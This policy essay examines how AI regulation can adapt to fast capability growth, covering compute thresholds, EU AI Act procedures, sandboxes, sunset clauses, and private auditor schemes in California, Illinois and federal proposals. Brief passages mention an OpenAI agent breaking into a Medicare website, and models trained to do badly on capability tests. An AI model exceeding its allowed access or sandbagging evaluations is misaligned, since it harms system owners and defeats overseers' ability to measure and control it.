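Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every four months. If regulators revise a rule every two years, capability doubles six times between revisions, so models become 64 times as capable by that measure, compared with about 2.8 times if regulators revise the rule every six months.

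The actual doubling time is uncertain. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute, which requires success 80 percent of the time, estimated 4.2 months in May 2026.

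| Doubling time | Change in 24 months | Change in 12 months | Change in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 295-fold | 17-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 196 days | 13-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.9-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time thus matter far more over two years than over six months. Revising rules frequently protects a regulator from bad forecasts as well as from fast progress. The measurements have also become less reliable. METR has corrected its method, which lowered recent models' scores by up to 20 percent, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can work on tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous.

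Revising a rule more often helps less if each revision takes a long time. If a regulator revises a rule every six months but needs nine months to turn test results into a binding rule, the evidence behind the rule will be 15 months old just before the next revision. If AI capability doubles every four months, it will have grown about 13-fold since the tests. Legislators could not rewrite a whole statute at this pace, and companies could not keep up. A more practical law would fix the duties and the procedure for years and let a regulator change the tests and thresholds within months.

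### Computing and capability thresholds

The simplest trigger is the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, so it knows which rules will apply. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

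A fixed computing threshold becomes a less accurate measure of a model's capability every year. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months since 2012. On that trend, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in August 2024 would need about an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold. They also cite research finding that most improvements made after training, such as better prompts and access to tools, raised performance as much as using five times the training computing would have, often for less than 1 percent of the cost of the original training. A model trained with a fifth of the threshold amount could therefore perform like one at the threshold. Computing for longer on each answer raises performance further without any more training.

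Lowering the computing threshold would bring in harmless models, since far more companies can afford smaller training runs. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they come later and are easier to dispute. A test may underestimate a model's abilities because the testers spent too little on it, as Britain's institute warned about hacking tests, or because the developer trained the model to do badly. Regulators can use computing to decide which models need tests, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

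The AI Act allows some of this flexibility. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission may designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

### Who can revise the AI Act

The Act can be revised at several speeds. The Commission can make the fastest general changes through delegated acts, which amend the details of a law that the European Parliament and the Council of member governments have passed.

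| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Parliament and Council, by passing a new law | The full legislative process |
| List of high-risk uses | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council can block it; removing a use must not lower overall protection |
| Computing threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council can block it |
| Status of one model | Commission, by decision | The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months |
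| Code of practice | Outside experts, with developers and the Commission's AI Office | The Commission judges whether the code is adequate |

Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. The Commission holds that power for five years from August 2024, after which it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. This is a reasonable compromise between speed and control, because the Commission can act without a new law, but either the elected Parliament or the Council, which represents elected governments, can stop it.

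The code of practice fills in what the Act leaves vague, such as how a developer should assess a serious risk. Experts can update a code more easily than a law, but companies choose whether to sign the code. The first code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. Most of the leading American developers signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

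The biggest revision so far used none of these fast procedures. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a new law that would postpone the duties on high-risk uses because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that it took effect on July 27, six days before most of those duties would have begun. The law moved them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also tightened the rules by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

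The Omnibus took about eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because writing a new law takes longer than changing dates, but it does show that legislators can act quickly when a deadline is close and industry wants the change. Under the new dates, people refused a job or a benefit by AI must wait another 16 months for protections that legislators had already agreed on, including human oversight under Article 14.

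The Commission had first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The Commission's trigger would have tied the start date more closely to the standards' readiness, but companies could not have planned around it, and the standards' writers could have delayed the law by working slowly.

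The most common objection to adaptive rules is that they reduce legal certainty. A company that spends several years building a data centre wants to know which rules will apply when it opens, and it may not invest if the regulator can change them afterwards. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a changing one that upsets their plans. They also heard officials worry that frequent changes make an agency look weak, and that reviewing old rules uses money needed for new ones. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty for companies by publishing in advance what would trigger a change and by giving a fixed period of notice, except when the danger is urgent. Companies would then know how the rules might change, though not exactly what they will be.

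### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product under supervision, usually with a limited number of customers and some relief from the normal rules. Financial regulators spread the idea, and *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites figures showing about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide by 2023. The AI Act, as adopted, required every member state to have one for AI by August 2026.

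The best measurements come from the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered it with similar firms that had not, using the entry of firms in successive groups. Firms that entered raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any. This suggests that supervision reassures investors, but it does not show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules, the results that matter most for AI.

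Koh and Sanguanmoo use a mathematical model to study what kind of sandbox would protect the public. In the model, a company develops a technology that may be safe or harmful. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator and learns more about the technology as it develops it, and neither can undo that development. They find that the regulator should let the company proceed without extra taxes up to a hard limit, and raise or lower that limit as the regulator learns more. This policy gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company learns privately. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so the company can trust the regulator to keep to it.

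The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". When harm is rare but extreme, a period without disaster makes a company slightly more confident, so it continues when a more cautious regulator with the same information would stop. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe every year. After three years without a catastrophe, the chance that it is safe rises only from 50 to 58 percent, but a company with much to gain may consider that enough to continue.

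The result assumes that the regulator shares the public's interests, can see how far the company has gone, and can enforce the limit. Enforcement is hard if the technology has already spread through openly available models. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a more concrete version of the same idea in medicine, called adaptive licensing. A regulator approves a drug early for a limited group of patients, tracks the results through registries and health records, and then adjusts the licence. An AI regulator could likewise allow a powerful model first for a few hundred security specialists and widen access as the evidence improves.

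### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a rule or power expires unless someone renews it. Normally, the opponents of a law need a majority to repeal it, but with a sunset clause, its supporters need a majority to keep it.

American surveillance law shows the value and limits of expiry dates. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two, Section 215, as its legal basis for secretly collecting the phone records of most Americans. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the provision's approaching expiry in 2015 helped force a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date worked only once the public knew what the government was doing, because at the earlier renewal most legislators had too little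 information to object.

Government powers should lapse unless the legislature renews them, but lasting safety duties should remain in force until the regulator or legislature replaces them. A president whose emergency power over AI companies expires by default must persuade legislators to extend it. But if a safety duty expires by default, the companies could end it just by delaying the vote. The yearly expiry in the network-attack example suits a restriction on one model because the general duty to secure dangerous models would stay in place.

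### When the rules get weaker

Flexible rules can be loosened as easily as tightened, and competition tends to loosen them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a recent example. In the 2023 version, the company promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

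A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers may set the pace, and that a promise a company will not keep is worse than none. The new policy also added regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. But the promise to pause had been valuable because keeping it would hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged whether it still made sense and had a commercial interest in the answer. It later refused the defence department's contract at great cost, so giving way under pressure cannot be the whole explanation. With a pause, Anthropic would have lost its position among developers while doing little to slow the others.

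A public rule that binds every developer removes much of this pressure, because no developer falls behind its competitors by obeying it. Companies can still try to weaken the rule. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) wrote that more than 150 lobbyists had apparently worked to gut Colorado's AI Act, and that the Act had lost its duty of care and impact assessments. MacCleery campaigns for stronger regulation, and the number of lobbyists doesn't prove that they caused the change. But frequent revision favours whoever can afford to attend every review. A company with a permanent legal team can argue over each new threshold, while a small civil rights group may manage one review in five.

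An adaptive regulator can fall into regulatory capture in this way, serving the industry it is meant to check. It can reduce the risk by having different people assess the evidence and change the rule, and by publishing the evidence before the decision. It could also pay for expert help for groups that cannot afford it.

Presidents can also interfere with a scheduled revision. The EPA proposed a stricter limit on ozone in 2010. According to Resources' *Making Sense of Ozone*, environmental groups had agreed to suspend a lawsuit over the old limit because the Obama administration promised to revisit it. In September 2011, with the final rule ready and the economy weak, President Obama asked the agency to withdraw it, and the agency did not tighten the limit until 2015. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Obama and Ozone* objected that the president had replaced the law with his own view of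 the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* (2002) notes that the agency must set these limits to protect health without considering cost.

AI rules that rest on presidential orders are even easier to change. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in January 2025. A president could also tighten rules selectively, for instance by setting a threshold just low enough to catch a company that had refused a government contract. Courts can check this more easily if the law requires the regulator to use published tests, apply them to every company and give reasons for each change.

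### Congress after the 2026 election

A law from Congress would last longer than an order, and the November 2026 election made such a law somewhat more likely. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to the Associated Press count in Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). A slightly later tally in The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) is at least 259, with a recount still to come in Minnesota. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, including two who vote with the party, according to Associated Press figures in Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026). AFP reports the same total in Deccan Chronicle's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority* (2026).

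These majorities are not enough for Democrats to legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 32 Republican representatives. Before the election, President Trump threatened to veto everything a Democratic Congress passed, but he later suggested he might cooperate on healthcare.

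Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes because some prominent Republicans want to act, but he doubts that two thirds of Congress would support rules strong enough to matter. He expects more from bipartisan measures, such as protecting AI models from theft, and from funding the federal testing centre through budget bills that a president can hardly veto. Congress can also question executives under oath without passing a law. Wiblin wants much stricter regulation, so his view of what is necessary is contested, but his account of the votes matches the seat counts.

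Delegation is harder still, because any federal regulator Congress empowers now will probably answer to a president whom most members of Congress oppose. Democrats may fear that the administration would use the regulator's powers to weaken the rules or punish companies it dislikes, as it tried to do with Anthropic. Republicans may fear what the next Democratic president would do with the same powers. Writing every threshold into the statute would avoid both dangers, but the thresholds would soon be outdated, and a later Congress might not have the votes to change them.

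The Supreme Court has also narrowed what agencies can do with vague instructions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Congress cannot copy the European check on delegated acts, because in 1983 the court struck down laws that let one house cancel an executive decision. Blocking a new rule now takes a vote of both houses and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

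Congress could still write a narrower delegation. The statute might name the tests, set starting thresholds and allow an agency to change them by a limited amount each year. It could let the agency tighten the rules temporarily within days, but require it to publish evidence and give several months' notice before loosening them. If the agency missed a review, the existing duty would continue and anyone affected could sue, as environmental groups did over air pollution. Such a law would give the president fewer choices than a general power to regulate AI, and it would meet the Supreme Court's demand for clear permission.

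Wiblin also recommends drafting good legislation before the next serious AI incident, because Congress may act within days of it while knowing little about the subject. The Patriot Act shows the danger of writing surveillance law hastily after a crisis. According to MacCleery, the White House's March 2026 framework would have Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. If Congress did this and then could not agree on revisions, the federal rules would stay fixed and the states could no longer adapt their own.

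### Citizen panels

Some choices about thresholds are technical, such as how to measure a model's hacking ability. Others concern how much risk the public should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper services, and experts have no special right to decide that. The public could help decide through a citizen panel, a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence from several sides and make recommendations. Bullock and colleagues want governments to try public deliberation on a large scale, and reviewing changes to AI rules would be a well-defined place to start.

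Oregon has used something similar for its referendums. A panel of about two dozen voters spends several days questioning supporters and opponents of a proposal, then writes a short statement that the state sends to every voter. A citizens' panel on AI could do the same when a regulator wants to loosen a rule or make a temporary restriction permanent. The regulator would have to answer the panel in writing, and if most of the panel objected to a loosening, the legislature would have to vote on it. The regulator could tighten rules temporarily without waiting for the panel, because even a few weeks' delay could be dangerous.

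Panels are harder for lobbyists to capture than a permanent committee, because nobody knows in advance who will serve and the members have no careers to protect. But whoever selects the witnesses and writes the briefing papers can still steer the result. Most people who are invited decline, so the members may be unusually interested in politics. A panel of 50 is also too small to work as an opinion poll, because chance alone could easily put 60 percent of the members on one side even if the public were evenly split. The members' reasons are therefore more useful than the exact vote.

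Governments can also ignore a panel. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he and his government later dropped or weakened many of them. The convention's 150 members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A duty to reply and a compulsory vote would make it harder to ignore a panel quietly, though a legislature determined to loosen a rule could still reject the panel's recommendation.

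## Independent auditors under public supervision

A regulator that revises its rules every few months still has to find out whether companies follow them. Developers know their models best but have a commercial reason to judge them leniently. Public testing institutes are more neutral, but they are small and exposed to political pressure. Another option is for private auditors, supervised by the government, to check the companies.

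### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the fullest version of this idea. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company that the scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark see two gaps in current AI law. Legislators can ban discrimination or demand safety, but they struggle to turn these aims into technical requirements for a model, so they tend to leave the details to standards bodies. The committees of these bodies consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, each business writes its own objectives for matters such as fairness. Hadfield and Clark object that people who answer to the public should make such choices. They also had to pay about $2,500 to read the 14 AI standards on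 sale in 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

Their alternative works in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It might be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. The government licenses several private regulators, either companies or nonprofits, that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
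3. Every AI company in that field must hire one of them. The company chooses the regulator, pays it, and may switch to another.
4. The private regulator supervises its clients. It can write rules, inspect data, build software that watches for dangerous behaviour, and collect fines if the government authorises it to.
5. The government measures the results among each regulator's clients. If they fall short, it can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

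This design first appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because they must all achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep their licences.

Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the danger that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer of the most capable models needs a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would award the licences. They would start with the general principle that a company's tests must give high confidence that a model does not help terrorists produce certain toxins. They would re-examine licence holders often and add more precise measures as they learned.

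This example is much harder than that of self-driving cars. Car accidents are common enough to count, but nobody can compare red-teaming companies by how many biological attacks their clients' models have assisted. The experts would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, which is much of the technical work the scheme is supposed to spare the government. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own technical staff.

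Governments can also require measurable outcomes that are harmful. A Chinese technical standard for chatbots requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. The standard implements rules requiring AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". Private auditors could enforce such a target very efficiently. Licensing them therefore does not restrain a government that sets oppressive goals, and the scheme depends on courts and elections for that.

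### Why it might adapt faster than an agency

If the law sets only the required outcome, a private regulator can change its tests as soon as models change, without waiting months for a new rule. It can also raise money from investors and pay engineers as much as AI companies do. Hadfield and Clark think government is poorly suited to inventing new technology for supervision, and that companies will invent it only if they can sell it. A government would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

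The scheme would also spread expertise. A president who took control of a single public institute would control most of what the state knows about AI. If there were several licensed bodies, the rest could still contradict the official account, and each would have a reason to expose a competitor that cheats. The government could threaten all their licences at once, however, so a law would have to let them challenge a revocation in court.

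Hadfield and Clark admit that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an auditor has n clients who pay equal fees. If it reports a serious problem at one client, that client leaves and the auditor loses one fee. If it hides the problem, it loses all n fees if the government finds out and revokes its licence, and none otherwise. Reporting the problem is more profitable only if the chance of discovery exceeds 1/n. For an auditor with 20 clients, that chance must exceed 5 percent. If six developers were split equally among three auditors, each auditor would have two clients, and the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

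The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation and professional pride, all of which favour honesty. But the threat to revoke a licence also becomes less believable with so few auditors, because clients would have no other firm to hire. American prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when charging the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters might have reduced the number of very large accounting firms from four to three. They accepted a payment and an outside monitor instead.

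### California's two tiers of auditor

California has adopted parts of this design in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, told CBS News that the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework".

Her law creates a register of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 nobody may sell a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor must give the state its standard operating procedure, including any standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable. It must also keep its evidence for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, and an auditor may not punish an employee who does so. The state can remove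 an auditor that breaks the rules, but must first give it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

The independence rules restrict an auditor's past ties to the client more than its future ones. An auditor may not assess its own work or have any interest in the client, beyond a reasonable fee, that would impair its judgement. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law leaves this out, so an auditor could join the client within days of signing a favourable report.

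The second law creates a higher, voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to show technical skill and independence and to propose the tests they will use. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The state can suspend or terminate an IVO's status for reasons including misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

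Banning fees that depend on an audit's result does not remove the financial pressure on auditors, because a dissatisfied client can hire someone else the next year. The law also reserves places for engineers from competing AI companies and for AI safety experts in the working groups that advise on standards. It reserves none for consumer groups or unions, although the agency that runs the scheme may consult them. This gives the industry early influence over the rules for its auditors.

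The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. No company has to hire an IVO, and the main incentive to do so is legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company underwent an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, but a jury could still find the developer negligent. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear. The wording covers undergoing an audit, whatever the result, so a developer might cite one that found serious faults, although the plaintiff would then want to see the findings.

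California also leaves out the first step of Hadfield and Clark's design. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no commission, and the state sets no safety level that models must reach. The state checks who the auditors are and how they work, but doesn't decide what they should demand of companies.

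### Order N-9-26 and a change of governor

The two laws gave the state until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for IVOs and until January 1, 2029 to open the register. On September 18, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed this up. According to a summary on Mondaq, the IVO rules are now due by May 1, 2027, but the summary gives two dates for the register, May 1 and December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

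All these new dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor could revoke the order, and the later dates in the statutes would then apply.

The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026 to develop recommendations on stronger measures with national experts and send them to the governor. These measures included placing IVOs inside the leading AI companies, having the IVOs verify the companies' safety plans and risk assessments, and requiring a government-verified "kill switch" for the most capable models. The agency also had to consider whether companies should report incidents in which they lose control of a model. A kill switch would need the same limits as the emergency powers discussed earlier.

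### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a voluntary accord in Washington

Illinois's SB 315 requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the terms that the Illinois legislature passed. Each developer must write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the auditor's report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

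The Illinois audit largely measures a company against its own plan, so a developer that follows a weak plan exactly could pass while one that misses a single deadline in a cautious plan fails. Hadfield and Clark's scheme avoids this by having the government set the required outcome, although such an outcome is hard to define for rare disasters.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the White House accord of September 29, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have four layers of control. The first monitors what models can do and whether they try to hack or enter other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all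 three. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On December 3 the White House announced dates for these promises. According to CNA, the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they would introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. These dates are much earlier than those in Illinois or California, but no law penalises a company for missing them.

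In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would create a stricter system. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. Crowell & Moring report that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, also includes independent evaluation. The table compares the three existing arrangements with the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

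| | California | Illinois | White House accord | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory? | Registration is, from 2029; hiring an auditor is not | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | The company | The company, from licensed IVOs |
| Access | No general right of access; the report must list any gaps | All material reasonably necessary | Not specified | Unredacted material, staff and records |
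| What the public sees | Details of auditors and their methods, but not necessarily audit results | A summary of the findings | No duty to publish | Periodic summaries across all audits |
| After a failed audit | The company receives suggested remedies | The report lists deviations and possible improvements; the attorney general can read it | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem | The centre can refer the case to the attorney general |

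In all four, the company chooses its own auditor, and none automatically stops the release of a model that fails. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

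### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year may miss what happens between visits. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website was internal, so a check limited to public models would not have covered it. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow training as it happens, read incident reports and question staff before a problem spreads.

On September 12, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Order N-9-26, issued six days after the essay, raised the question of whether California should require something similar. The federal dates that CNA reported are for hiring an external auditor, which a company could do without embedding anyone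 permanently. The pledges are still weaker than a rule, because a company could withdraw from them if an evaluator became inconvenient.

The usefulness of these evaluators depends heavily on what they may say in public. In June, Anthropic proposed giving evaluators access to a developer's full risk report and most capable models. The evaluators would publish their own review, stating whether they disagreed with the company and whether it had blacked out too much of the public version. They could publish their concerns as long as they protected trade secrets and national security information. Without the right to publish, an embedded evaluator who discovered a danger might be able to report it only to the company that created it.

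People who work inside a company every day may also come to see things its way. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed supervisors in the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

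### Credit ratings before 2008

Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies as one of two cautionary examples for their own proposal. These private companies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. American regulators began recognising certain agencies in 1975 and used their ratings to decide, for example, how much capital a financial firm needed. Sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, much as AI developers would choose and pay auditors.

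The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the credit rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" in its 2011 report. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of them. In 2008 examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that analysts rated deals while aware of their firm's business interest in winning them.

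The government also lacked the power to correct the rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark point out that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that there was no formal public oversight. Congress gave the SEC authority to supervise them in 2006, late in the mortgage boom, but the same law barred it from regulating the ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC could not have revoked an agency's status merely because its ratings were wrong. In a regulatory market, by contrast, whether an auditor keeps its licence depends mainly on the accuracy of its work.

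The comparison is worrying because credit ratings were easier to check than AI safety audits. Investors can compare a rating with whether the borrower repaid. Even so, the errors in the ratings became obvious only when house prices fell. An auditor's mistaken finding that an AI model is safe might go unnoticed for years.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The second warning comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf because it does not have enough engineers to check everything. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

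In a report published in September 2020, the House transport committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who did this delegated work reported possible undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. In 2021 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

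The case partly supports regulatory markets, since an outside auditor would have been more independent than Boeing's own staff. But it also shows that a government can delegate so much that it no longer understands the work. Hadfield and Clark say the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes. Under their scheme, companies would pay for most of the checking, but taxpayers would still fund the people who check the auditors, and legislators may cut that budget when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

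Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and anyone who interferes with their work can face a penalty. AI laws could copy both rules for embedded evaluators.

### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

The most direct remedy for both failures is to have someone other than the audited organization assign the auditor. Congress came close to this for credit ratings in 2010, when it told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign a rating agency to each new security. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never created the board.

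*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a field experiment in India that tested the idea. The state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For two years, the researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for some of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

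Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An engineer can remeasure smoke in an afternoon, but repeating an AI evaluation may take weeks and require access to the same version of the model. The experiment is still the best evidence that the same kind of auditor behaves differently when the client no longer chooses and pays them.

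AI regulators could use all of these changes. Anthropic's June proposal already includes public money or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. A public testing institute could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, which would raise the chance of discovery in the earlier calculation. The institute would have to recheck most of the work of an auditor with only two clients, but this would be affordable with six large developers.

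If officials assigned the auditors, a president could send a hostile auditor to a company that had refused a government contract and a friendly one to its competitor. Drawing the auditor by lot from a public list would prevent this, but the law would still have to stop the government from removing auditors it disliked from the list before the draw.

Making auditors liable for careless work would make them pay for mistakes that the government fails to notice. But courts are slow. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion over its mortgage ratings in 2015, seven years after the financial crash. Heavy liability could also drive small auditors out of a market that already has too few. Insurance and a cap on damages for honest mistakes would help, but the cap should not apply to an auditor that knowingly hides a danger.

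### The objection about conflicting standards

Business groups accept the principle of independent audits more readily than the details. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures and too few people to do the work. The Illinois law nevertheless calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Until such standards exist for AI, two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

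The Chamber also opposed the commission in the earlier version of SB 813. It argued that the commission's seven members could not write standards for every industry that uses AI, and that companies would not know whether those standards were advice or law. The final version partly addresses this objection by requiring the state to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, and to let a company reuse an audit that meets substantially similar requirements.

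Companies could still face several audit systems at once. A developer might need an annual audit for Illinois, an external auditor under the accord and an IVO in California to strengthen its defence in court. The accord's signatories also plan to write their own standards, which could differ from either state's. The extra cost would matter little to OpenAI but could be serious for a smaller company selling AI to hospitals or banks.

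Hadfield and Clark propose letting auditors operate across borders while each government decides which of them to accept. In their example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of ordinary people, like juries. One country accepts all seven, another rejects the panels, and a third rejects the three that examine only training data. A company that chose a regulator using statistical tests could sell in all three countries under that one regulator, even if each country set a different target.

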